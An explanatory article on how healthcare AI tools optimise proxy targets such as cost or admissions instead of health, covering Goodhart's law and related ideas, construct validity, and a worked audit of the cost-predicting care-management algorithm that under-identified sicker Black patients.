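# Stated goals and actual outcomes of AI tools in healthcare: how optimising a proxy goes wrong and how to check for it

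## What these tools are told to optimise, and why it is seldom health itself

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools in healthcare are computer programs that find patterns in past records and use them to sort patients, suggest decisions or write text. Hospitals use them to pick out patients who may get worse, clinics to fill their appointment books, insurers to review requests for treatment, and doctors to draft notes. Each tool has a stated goal, which is what the people who build, buy or deploy it say it is for, such as finding the sickest patients or cutting wasteful care. Each also has an actual target, which is the recorded quantity it predicts or optimises, such as next year's spending. The actual target is rarely the same as the stated goal and is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of one that is hard to measure.

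### From a patient's record to a decision

Ruth, an invented patient, is 71 and has heart failure and diabetes. Her health system runs a programme in which nurses telephone frail patients every week, but it has enough nurses to call only a few hundred people. To choose whom to call, it wants a predictive model, which is a formula that uses facts about a patient today to estimate what will happen later.

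The developers start with the records of, say, 100,000 earlier patients. From each record they take the inputs, which are facts available at the start of a year, such as age, diagnoses and past hospital stays. They also take the label, which is the outcome recorded at the end of the year that the model will learn to predict. Suppose the label is whether the patient had an unplanned hospital admission. In training, a computer adjusts the weight on each input until the formula's estimates fit the 100,000 labels as closely as possible. The calculation does not include how patients felt that year, so someone who was breathless all year but never went to hospital gets the same label as someone who was in good health.

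A very simple model of this kind, with weights made up for the example, looks like this:

z = −3.0 + 0.9 (if heart failure) + 0.4 (if diabetes) + 0.5 × (admissions last year)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts z to a number between 0 and 1, so that the score can be read as a probability. Ruth has both illnesses and had no admissions last year. Her z is −1.7 and her score is about 0.15, a 15 percent chance of an unplanned admission. The health system then sets a threshold score above which patients get a call. It chooses 20 percent based on how many nurses it has, so Ruth does not get a call.

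Last spring Ruth's legs swelled and she could hardly climb the stairs. A doctor would have admitted her, but she had no way of getting to the hospital and stayed at home. If she had gone, her z would be −1.2 and her score 23 percent, and a nurse would be phoning her every week. She would have been no more ill, but her utilisation would have been higher. Utilisation is the amount of care a person receives, and it depends on access as well as on illness.

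The ideal target is the quantity the tool would predict if it served its stated goal exactly, which here is something like "need for a nurse's help". Admissions track that need, but less well for people who have trouble reaching a hospital. When the label differs systematically from the ideal target, often by more for some groups than for others, researchers call the resulting error label choice bias. In the best-known case, a US score predicted cost instead of need and under-identified Black patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) retells this case for clinicians.

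The usual accuracy checks can miss this completely. They include discrimination, which is how well a score ranks patients, and calibration, which is whether people with the same score have the same outcome on average, whichever group they belong to. Suppose that 15 in 100 patients with Ruth's score do go into hospital, in town and in the countryside alike. The score is then well calibrated for admissions. But if country patients have to be sicker before they reach a hospital, it is badly calibrated for illness, and nobody will find that out by checking it against admissions.

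People choose the threshold separately from the formula. A low threshold catches more of the patients who need help but also raises more false alarms. Some tools do badly on both counts. Abdelqader and colleagues report that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed warning score for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalisations at one large academic centre and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

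### Why bills are in the data and health is not

AI tools are seldom trained on health itself because hardly anyone records it. Someone would have to ask patients repeatedly how breathless they are or whether they can still dress themselves, and would also have to ask people who never come in for care. Some results of good care take ten years to appear. A diagnosis enters the record only after a clinician has seen the patient and typed a code. Diagnoses can also be defined in different ways. Abdelqader and colleagues point out that developers can define "sepsis" by billing codes, surveillance criteria, clinicians' notes or the treatments given, and that each definition produces a different model. Bedside instruments also make errors. The finger clip that estimates blood oxygen misses dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

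Bills are different, because hospitals and doctors in the United States need them to get paid. Private insurers, mostly through employers, collect premiums and pay claims that list the patient, date, service and diagnosis code. Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, mostly pays hospitals a fixed sum per admission that depends on the diagnosis, and pays doctors for each service. About half of the people in Medicare are instead in private plans, which receive a monthly payment for each member. That payment rises with the member's recorded diagnoses, and a plan can keep, within limits, what it doesn't spend on care. Insurers also hold down spending through prior authorization, the requirement that they approve treatment before paying for it.

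Every insured patient leaves a dated, coded record of visits, tests, admissions and payments. These records cover whole populations in much the same format and cost developers little to use, so there are good reasons to use them. Cost is even the right target when the task is to set next year's budget. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, argues more generally that competitive systems cannot do without proxies, because decisions require ranking the options on a single scale, and someone has to build that scale with limited time and resources. Braganza's medical examples are patient numbers and profit, which stand in for patient health. Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, a study of recommender systems, similarly argues that developers can find better proxies, but never one identical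 to the thing it represents.

A convenient proxy can still be a poor one. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, warns that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important, and that people often choose a metric because the data are already available. The temptation to do this is especially strong with insurance claims.

### The tools in use in 2026

Risk scores like Ruth's are the oldest kind of tool and still the most common in hospitals. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey, 71 percent of hospitals reported predictive AI built into their electronic records, up from 66 percent a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare. The labels these scores are trained on are mostly recorded events, such as a readmission, a transfer to intensive care or a death.

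Triage and scheduling tools help set the order in which patients get care. A radiology tool moves a scan with a suspected lung clot to the top of the list. A scheduling tool predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so the clinic can book a second patient into the same slot. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for scheduling rose from 51 to 67 percent between 2023 and 2024, and the share using it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36 to 61 percent, the fastest growth of any use. Hospitals can easily count filled slots and paid bills while overlooking how long the second patient in a double-booked slot waits.

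Insurers use software in coverage review to sort prior authorization requests, approving some and passing others to a reviewer, or to estimate how long a patient should need in a nursing facility. The stated goal is usually to stop care that doesn't help patients. The results an insurer can measure right away are the money not paid out and the minutes spent on each request. Doctors have begun to automate their side of prior authorization too. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 43 percent of those who thought automated pre-authorization relevant to their practice were using it or expected to by the end of the year.

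Note-writing assistants, or ambient scribes, use generative AI to draft the record of a consultation from its audio. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5 percent of hospitals had generative AI in their records system in 2024 and another 24.7 percent planned to add it within a year. In early 2026, 72 percent of doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association said they used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81 percent also includes those who were unsure which tools their practice had.) Twenty-eight percent used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. The survey treats these as a single use, which is reasonable because in the United States the note is also the evidence for the bill. Scribes seem to save time and ease burnout in outpatient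 clinics, but Abdelqader and colleagues list the accuracy of the notes, and how well speech recognition handles different dialects, among the open questions.

Some patients use chatbots provided by a health system, and others use general-purpose ones at home. Nobody has a good count of how many patients use the general-purpose ones. In the same physician survey, 30 percent of doctors guessed that most of their patients were using AI, but only 8 percent said that most of their patients told them so. Developers commonly tune chatbots on people's ratings of the answers, and a patient can rate an answer highly even when it is bad for them.

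The meaning of "optimise" varies slightly between tools. A risk score is optimised during training to match a label. A scheduling tool may maximise an explicit sum. An AI scribe may have no health-related target, but if hospitals renew the contract based on minutes saved or revenue per visit, the vendor will improve whatever raises those figures. An auditor who reads only the code would miss this last kind of optimisation.

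### Goodhart, Campbell, Strathern and Kerr

People who worry about such targets usually cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it is used as a target. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to help control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, told a conference in Sydney that year that a regularity found in past figures "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it for control, a claim that Goodhart (2006) later applied to the euro area. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" based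 on limited observation. He adds that an authority that has set a target wants to show success and may look away when others manipulate the figures, a risk that buyers of software might note.

According to Manheim, the American social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea before Goodhart, though in a different form. Goodhart was writing about prediction, and claimed that old statistical patterns stop holding when the rules change. Campbell was concerned with how people behave. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. He admitted that his evidence was largely anecdotal. In one example, police forces judged by the share of crimes solved gave burglars lighter sentences for confessing to extra burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed.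 In another, employment office staff who were rated by the number of people they placed in jobs concentrated on the easiest cases. The employment example applies readily to medicine.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence most people quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), which is about the audit of British universities, and it tightens a paraphrase by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's and much stronger, since Goodhart said only that statistical regularities "tend to" collapse.

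In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) argues that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of the rest. In one of his cases, a health insurer judged its claims staff by returned cheques and letters of complaint. Patients complained when they were paid too little but not when they were paid too much, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" In another, a Florida county paid psychiatrists $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent, and 570 of the 598 proceedings completed in 1993 ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees were badly designed, but that figure is weaker evidence of their effect than Kerr implies, because most people who reach such a hearing may well be incapacitated.

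Kerr's causes of bad reward systems include a fascination with "objective" criteria, a bias towards whatever is visible, and hypocrisy, since sometimes the people in charge are getting exactly what they wanted and merely say otherwise. Kerr does not hold that rewards explain all behaviour. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) complains that later accounting researchers forgot this and treated measuring and paying as enough to get the behaviour an organisation wants.

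Of the four, Kerr comes closest to Ruth's case. Goodhart and Campbell describe measures that became less reliable after people began to rely on them, which also happens to medical scores. But nobody had gamed anything when Ruth's score came out at 15 percent. Admissions already differed from need when the developers chose the label, and they trained the model to predict admissions alone. Checking the model against that label can only show whether it predicts admissions. The people who build, buy or audit such a tool have to decide which other outcomes to judge it by.

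## Writing down the stated goal, the actual target and the other outcomes at stake

An auditor who wants to judge a tool by something other than its own label first has to find out what the tool is for. Many organisations do not have a single list of the tools they use, so *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide that draws on work with healthcare providers, insurers and regulators, starts with an inventory. It counts as an algorithm any quantitative information presented to a decision-maker to inform a decision, so the list includes scores that nurses add up by hand as well as machine-learning models. Because staff may not think of such scores as algorithms, the playbook recommends asking people open questions about how they make decisions, and searching the records system for variable names that contain "score", "index" or "risk". *To stop algorithmic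 bias, we first have to define it*, a shorter Brookings article by some of the same people, suggests recording each tool's source, its owner, the population it serves, and its ideal and actual targets.

### Three questions for each tool

The auditor then asks which decision the tool informs, what an ideal tool would tell the person making that decision, and which recorded variable the tool actually predicts. Staff often can't answer the last question. In the playbook's worked example, the auditor asks a team lead what the team's "risk engine" predicts, and the lead says it predicts risk. The auditor learns from the developer's promotional material that it actually predicts each patient's total medical spending over the next year.

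Obermeyer and colleagues put the answers in a table with four columns. This is a condensed version:

| Tool and decision | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the gap is wider for some groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management: who gets extra help | Health needs | Total cost of care | Spending is lower for equally sick Black patients |
| Emergency Severity Index: who gets seen first | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance among equally urgent cases |
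| 6-Clicks mobility score: where a patient goes after hospital | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | The same physical limits matter more to people with little income |
| No-show prediction: clinic scheduling | Choosing not to come | Any missed appointment | Some groups face more barriers to attending |
| Disease onset: who gets preventive care | New disease, such as heart failure | A diagnosis code in a transaction with an insurer | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |
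| Kellgren-Lawrence grade: how bad knee arthritis is | Severity of the arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

The authors rate the risk of bias as high in all six rows, presumably because they picked the rows as illustrations, so the table doesn't show how common the problem is. They cite Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), who argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. The title alludes to Kerr.

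The mobility score can mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose two patients both need someone to lean on to reach the bathroom. One has a husband at home and can pay for an aide, while the other lives alone on a small pension. They get the same score, but only the first can manage at home. The score therefore understates how much help people with little money will need.

When a model predicts disease onset, the label is a diagnosis code. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that diagnostic labels can reflect a clinician's judgement and a clinic's lack of resources as well as the disease. Patients with undiagnosed heart failure are labelled as healthy in the training data, and the model learns that people like them are at low risk. Obermeyer and colleagues met a similar problem when a partner wanted to find patients with high blood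 sugar. If they had trained a model on everyone, people who had never had the blood test would have been treated as if their results were low.

The knee grade has a different weakness, which is that a patient in severe pain can get a low grade if radiologists don't see the cause on the X-ray. A doctor who relies on the grade may then doubt the pain. The playbook's ideal target, the severity of the arthritis, is also open to question, because the harm the playbook points to is overlooked pain, and most patients would probably choose to measure pain.

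### The emergency triage example

More than 70 percent of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index for triage. A nurse gives each arriving patient a level from I (most critical) to V by judging how urgent the case is and, for less urgent cases, estimating how many types of resources it will need. Blood tests, scans and intravenous fluids count as resources, but tablets and crutches do not.

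A large academic medical centre worked with Obermeyer and colleagues because it worried that resource use was a biased stand-in for urgent illness. The team started from the decision about who gets a rapid initial assessment. This assessment uses few resources, and staff can move on if the patient doesn't need immediate care. But a critically ill patient left in the waiting room may be seriously harmed. The team therefore cared more about false negatives (critically ill patients the tool misses) than false positives (false alarms), and paid particular attention to sensitivity, the share of critical cases the tool catches.

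In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 arrivals are critically ill. A strict rule sends 100 people for rapid assessment and catches 13 of the 20. A looser rule sends 200 and catches 18. At five minutes each, the extra 100 assessments take about eight hours of staff time and find five more people whose lives may be in danger. Most hospitals would accept that. The trade-off is different in a care-management programme with a fixed number of places, because giving a place to someone who doesn't need it denies one to someone who does.

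To measure the ideal target, the team asked emergency physicians and experienced nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. Physicians and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes available in the hospital's records. By this measure, the existing index identified critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. The playbook gives no figures for the difference.

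In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. They had emergency physicians and nurses define what counts as a critical case. Of the patients who needed a critical intervention, triage nurses had put only 65.9 percent in the top two levels of the index. Overall, the nurses placed 3.3 percent of patients too low and 28.9 percent too high. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients had an 18.5 percent higher risk of being placed too low than White patients.

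These definitions also count the resources each patient used, so the standard used to judge triage contains part of the proxy it is meant to test. If staff order fewer tests for a Black patient than the illness requires, the study may count a correct triage level as too high. The results do not cover version 5 of the index, which came out in 2023. A few false alarms do little harm, but Sax and colleagues warn that efforts to miss fewer patients may give more patients too urgent a triage level, which can add to crowding.

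The groups that are missed also vary from place to place. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, which covers behavioural-health visits, reports that nurses gave Black, Hispanic and White children too low a triage priority at nearly the same rate, a little over 8 percent. The rate was 10.4 percent for families who preferred Spanish and 8.3 percent for those who preferred English, a difference that an auditor who compared only racial groups would have overlooked.

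### How a goal turns into a variable

Problem formulation is data scientists' term for turning a real-world problem into a prediction task. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes one case, based on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. The company sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and a manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team tried to predict credit scores instead, and then just whether a score was above 500. It had scores for only about a tenth of the leads, often as ranges such as 476 to 525 that included values on both sides of 500. The best model did slightly better than a coin toss, and the company halted the project.

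Each step was reasonable, and each changed who stood to gain. A model of dealers' past decisions would have given most applicants some chance of a loan, but it would also have copied the dealers' prejudices. A cut-off at 500 would have shut out everyone below it, but it might have led dealers to consider people they used to turn away. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is obviously fairer. They also report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics. The available data, the cost of buying more and the needs of the business shaped the choice far more.

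For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, seven of them in healthcare. One wanted to predict the complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, which proved hard to predict. The data scientist switched to kidney function, which was so closely related to the laboratory measurements already in the data that the model may not have been predicting anything new. The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee said that a clinical tool would need more caution. Across the interviews, people were flexible about whether the target captured the right thing (validity), but several had fixed cut-offs for accuracy. One would go ahead only if a model scored at least 0.7 on a standard measure of how well it separates positive from negative cases, on which guessing scores 0.5. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people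 treat accuracy more strictly because it comes as a single number.

The form of the target can also change whom a model selects. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes research on tax audits in which the selection changed greatly when the model predicted the amount of misreported tax instead of whether it exceeded a threshold. A hospital faces a similar choice between predicting how many days a patient will spend in hospital and predicting whether the patient will be admitted at all. An auditor should therefore ask the developers which targets they tried and dropped, and why.

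### Whether the variable measures the right thing

Social scientists have dealt with this problem for much longer than computer scientists. They call something like "ability to live at home" a construct, which is an idea that nobody can observe directly and that researchers have to infer from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, divide it into seven aspects, which can be applied to the mobility score like this:

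- Face validity: do the scores look plausible? A patient who can't stand should score worse than one who walks around the ward.
- Content validity: does the score cover everything that matters for living at home, and nothing else? It leaves out money, stairs and whether anyone can help.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with a measure that researchers have already validated?
- Discriminant validity: does it pick up something it shouldn't? If patients with poor English score lower because they misunderstood the instructions, it is partly a language test.
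- Predictive validity: does it predict related things that are not part of the score, such as falls at home?
- Hypothesis validity: does it bear out what people have good reason to believe, for example that weeks in bed make it harder to live alone?
- Consequential validity: what happens to people when hospitals use it, and is that acceptable?

Agreement between measures can be falsely reassuring. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of crime-risk scores that agree because they all rely on arrests. Two triage scores that both count resources would probably agree for a similar reason.

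### Who chooses the goal

Suppose Ruth, the invented patient with heart failure, finally gets to hospital and recovers enough to leave. The hospital has bought an invented tool that recommends whether patients should go home or to a nursing facility. Its stated goal is "the right place to recover", but its actual target is whether a patient went home and stayed out of hospital for 30 days.

Ruth wants to sleep in her own bed and would accept some risk of a fall. Her doctor is more worried about the fall. Her insurer would like to pay for fewer days in a facility. Members of the public, who help to fund Medicare and may need her hospital bed, want her to leave the hospital promptly. They could all agree on "the right place to recover" as a goal and still disagree about where Ruth should go. Obermeyer and colleagues write that the ideal target "embodies our value system", but the people with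 a stake in Ruth's care have at least four different value systems.

People who all want to improve health can still disagree about whom to help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, distinguish helping those at greatest risk from helping those who would benefit most. The first policy ranks patients by their chance of a bad outcome without help, Y(0). The second ranks them by how much help would reduce that chance, Y(0) − Y(1), where Y(1) is the chance with help. Suppose weekly calls from a nurse cut one patient's risk of admission from 40 to 38 percent and another's from 20 to 10 percent. A nurse would call the first patient under the first policy and the other under the second. Calling 100 patients of the second kind prevents ten admissions, against two for the first kind, but it means passing over the people at greatest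 risk. Liu and colleagues see good reasons for either policy and ask organisations to make their choice explicit.

Developers seldom involve patients when they make these choices. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) calls the process "ad-hoc, informal, and fueled by intuition" and argues for including policy makers and the groups most vulnerable to unfair results. At one health plan in the playbook, a committee of providers, employers, policy makers and patients wrote a framework for buying and using algorithms. Jacobs and Wallach add that such people should be involved early, because those most affected by a dispute about values find it hard to take part once it has become a dispute about mathematics.

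### The outcomes missing from the table

The playbook's table helps an auditor see whether a tool finds the right people. It has no column for what else might change once staff act on the results. Liu and colleagues borrow a useful device from programme evaluation, the logic model, which is a diagram that connects an organisation's resources and activities to a wide range of short-term and long-term outcomes. A simpler version is a list of outcomes that the tool could move without anyone intending it. For the invented discharge tool, the list might look like this:

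| Outcome | What the tool could change | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Beds free up sooner, but patients marked for a facility wait for a place there | Hours from emergency arrival to a bed; days spent waiting to leave |
| Untreated illness | Ruth gets worse at home and can't reach the hospital | Symptoms and deaths at home, through follow-up calls |
| Family burden | Her daughter cuts her working hours to look after her | Hours of unpaid care; lost pay |
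| Trust | Ruth feels that the hospital pushed her out and puts off her next visit | Complaints; late or missed follow-up visits |
| Clinicians' time | Therapists must write a justification whenever they overrule the tool | Minutes per case; number of overrides |
| Costs shifted to others | The insurer saves on nursing care, while the family pays for an aide | Families' spending; extra visits to community clinics |

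The row on untreated illness matters most. If Ruth gets worse at home and never comes back, she counts as a success under the tool's actual target. This is a hidden trade-off, in which a gain on the outcome being optimised causes a loss on one that nobody is measuring.

The other rows also have parallels in real care. Sax and colleagues cite research that links long emergency waits to more deaths and readmissions. Liu and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms from the Epic Sepsis Model can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to alerts. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* warns that a "high-risk" label can add to a patient's anxiety, especially in disadvantaged groups. The hospital already records waiting times and could easily log overrides, but it would have to ask families about the burden on them.

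### If people dispute the goal or the list is incomplete

A sceptic might call all this paperwork, since people will always disagree about what "benefit" means and the ideal target is just the opinion of whoever wrote it down. The list of outcomes can never be complete either, and the one above leaves out privacy and loneliness. Passi and Barocas would accept much of this, as they describe translations from goals into variables as "always imperfect and partial" and do not blame the car-loan team for failing to find a perfect one.

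But a written goal can be useful even if not everyone agrees with it. Jacobs and Wallach require only that developers state which understanding of a disputed idea they are using. Suppose the hospital replaces "the right place to recover" with "able to wash, eat and take medicines at home without unpaid help". A carers' group can now object to the word "unpaid", and a statistician can test whether staying out of hospital for 30 days has much to do with being able to wash and eat. Both would have been hard with the original wording. An incomplete list of harms is also useful, because staff can check for the harms on it and add new ones when complaints reveal them. It makes sense to begin with harms that are severe or hard to reverse, and with those that fall on people who had no say in buying the tool.

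A more serious worry is that developers will fill in the form afterwards, to fit whatever the data allowed. Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists go back and forth between goal and data, and they doubt that guidance that assumes careful top-down planning will have much effect. Obermeyer and colleagues want the ideal target written down before anyone works with the data. A team can reconcile the two positions by fixing the ideal target first, changing the actual target as often as needed, and logging a reason for each change. For the diabetes model, the log would show that kidney function replaced heart disease because it was easier to predict, and a hospital considering the model could decide whether that was a good enough reason.

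## Checking a score against patients' health: the algorithm that predicted cost

After writing down the ideal target, an auditor compares it with the tool's scores. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) for a commercial score that US hospitals were already using, the one in the first row of the playbook's table. They had the scores, their input data, the label, and the patients' medical records for the following year, which outside researchers rarely get all together. They had no contact with the score's maker until they had finished.

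### The programme and the score

Hospitals used the score to help choose patients for a care management programme much like the one at Ruth's health system. Patients in these programmes get dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, so that staff can catch problems before they become emergencies. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the people who will benefit most. They assume these are the people with the greatest needs, and they buy a score to find them. By industry estimates, scores of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study does not name the product, but according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) it was Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sells through its Optum division.

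The inputs came from one year of insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developers left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the next year.

The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent the primary care doctor background from the patient's records and asked whether the patient might benefit. It did neither for patients below the 55th percentile.

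The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Many appear in more than one year, so the data cover about 100,000 patient-years, 12 percent of them from Black patients. The patients were 51 years old on average, and all had insurance, 71 percent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

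In symbols, a score R is calibrated for an outcome Y if:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Nothing in the formula determines which outcome Y should be. Obermeyer and colleagues ran the check for two outcomes, health and cost.

The score predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only cost would have seen differences of 3 or 4 percent and probably approved the tool.

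The main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions a patient had during the year. At the 97th percentile of the score, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore typically needed about one more chronic condition than a White patient to reach that threshold.

Across the whole sample, Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with 1.9 active conditions on average against 1.2, and their scores were not high enough to reflect that. Simple averages of cost and score would have hidden this, because Black patients cost more ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores (the 52nd percentile on average, against the 50th). They also made up 17.7 percent of the patients above the 97th percentile, compared with 12 percent of the sample. Someone who looked only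 at these figures might conclude that the score favoured Black patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Black patients tended to get lower scores, which is true only when they are compared with equally sick White patients.

### Why the same illness led to a smaller bill

Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Some conditions cost more to treat than others, but the gap was still $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses.

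In a hypothetical example, a White patient and a Black patient each have four chronic conditions, but the White patient's care costs $12,000 a year and the Black patient's costs $10,200. A model that predicts both costs perfectly gives the White patient a higher score. If the Black patient develops a fifth condition that adds $1,800 a year, the two get the same score, although the Black patient is sicker. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because the model already predicts it perfectly.

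Black patients also had a different mix of costs, with less from inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and more from emergency visits and dialysis. Insurance alone cannot explain the gap, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to get to a clinic, take time off work or arrange child care, and that race may also matter directly, through discrimination or patients' distrust of doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor were more likely to accept recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Their study doesn't measure how much each reason contributes. Some of the gap could even come from White patients getting care that did them little good, but that would also make cost a poor measure of need.

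To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next pair were equally sick. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

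The 46.5 percent is better read as a measure of how unequal the original selection was than as a forecast of what a better tool would achieve. The swaps rely on illnesses recorded during the year, which nobody knows when the places are given out. They also give every condition equal weight, so arthritis counts as much as heart failure. A real score has to predict illness, and models that the researchers trained to do so brought the share to about 27 percent.

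### How to draw the graph

The health check produces a graph that any organisation with scores and medical records can draw. In the playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues turn it into a general procedure. With some practical details added, it goes like this:

1. Choose the groups to compare. Race is one option, but in some places the more important comparison may be between rural and urban patients, or between people who speak different languages at home. If the records lack race, statisticians can estimate it from surnames and addresses, which works for comparing groups but is unreliable for individuals.
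2. Take scores from a past date and rank the patients from lowest to highest. Divide them into bins, such as ten groups of equal size.
3. Choose a measure of the ideal target, such as active chronic conditions in the year after the score.
4. For each bin, calculate the average of that measure separately for each group.
5. Put the score on the horizontal axis and measured health on the vertical axis. Draw one line per group, with 95 percent confidence intervals.
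6. Look at the thresholds where staff make decisions. If the lines are hard to tell apart there, run a statistical test on the patients above the threshold.
7. Repeat with other measures of health on the vertical axis and the same scores on the horizontal axis.

If the lines coincide, patients with the same score are equally sick by that measure, whichever group they belong to. If one line is higher, people in that group have to be sicker to get the same score. Drawing the graph with the model's actual target as well helps to explain a gap. In the 2019 study, the two cost lines nearly coincided but the two illness lines did not, which suggested that the problem was the choice of cost as the label. If the cost lines had also been apart, the model might have been bad at predicting cost for one group.

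Small numbers are a problem at the top of the scale. A clinic with 5,000 patients has 150 in its top 3 percent. If 18 percent of them are Black, the average for Black patients is based on 27 people, and one or two very sick patients could shift it noticeably. Wider bins help. Pooling several years also helps, but the same patient can then count more than once, and the confidence intervals have to allow for that, as they did in the study.

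The programme can also distort the graph. If patients with high scores get a nurse's help and improve, they will look healthier than the score predicted. The researchers ran several tests for this and ruled out a large effect.

### Second opinions from blood pressure and blood tests

"Health" covers too much for a single measure. A count of chronic conditions doesn't distinguish between a patient whose diabetes is under control and one who is about to lose a foot. The study therefore repeated the check with measurements that reflect how severe an illness is:

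| Measure | What it reflects | Black patients compared with White patients at the same score | Who may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | Number of long-term illnesses | 4.8 against 3.8 at the 97th percentile | People without a diagnosis |
| Systolic blood pressure | Severity of high blood pressure | 5.7 mmHg higher | People who did not come in |
| HbA1c | Average blood sugar over about three months | 0.6 percentage points higher | People whose doctor did not order the test |
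| Creatinine | Kidney failure | Higher | People whose doctor did not order the test |
| Haematocrit | Anaemia, when it is low | Lower | People whose doctor did not order the test |
| LDL cholesterol | Risk of heart disease | Higher | People whose doctor did not order the test |

The researchers calculated that the blood pressure difference implies a 7.6 percent difference in deaths from all causes, and that the HbA1c difference implies a 30 percent difference. They based these estimates on earlier trials and long-term studies and did not count deaths among the hospital's own patients. The playbook describes the pattern slightly more cautiously than the original study, as holding for "most lab values and most percentiles of risk".

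According to the playbook, these measures depend on access to care, as cost does, and nobody knows the blood pressure of a patient who never comes in. The study may therefore have replaced one biased measure with several others.

The bias probably makes the gap in diagnoses look too small. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares blood tests with recorded diagnoses and reports that 2.6 percent of non-white participants had blood sugar in the diabetic range but no diagnosis on record, compared with 0.7 percent of white participants. If Black patients at the hospital also had more undiagnosed illness, the true difference at the 97th percentile was more than one condition.

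The blood tests are harder to judge. If doctors ordered an HbA1c test for most of their White patients but only for Black patients with obvious symptoms, the Black patients with results would be unusually sick, and the graph would exaggerate the gap. If the sickest Black patients never reached a clinic, the graph would understate the gap. Selective testing is less of a problem for blood pressure because staff take it at most visits, whatever the patient has come for.

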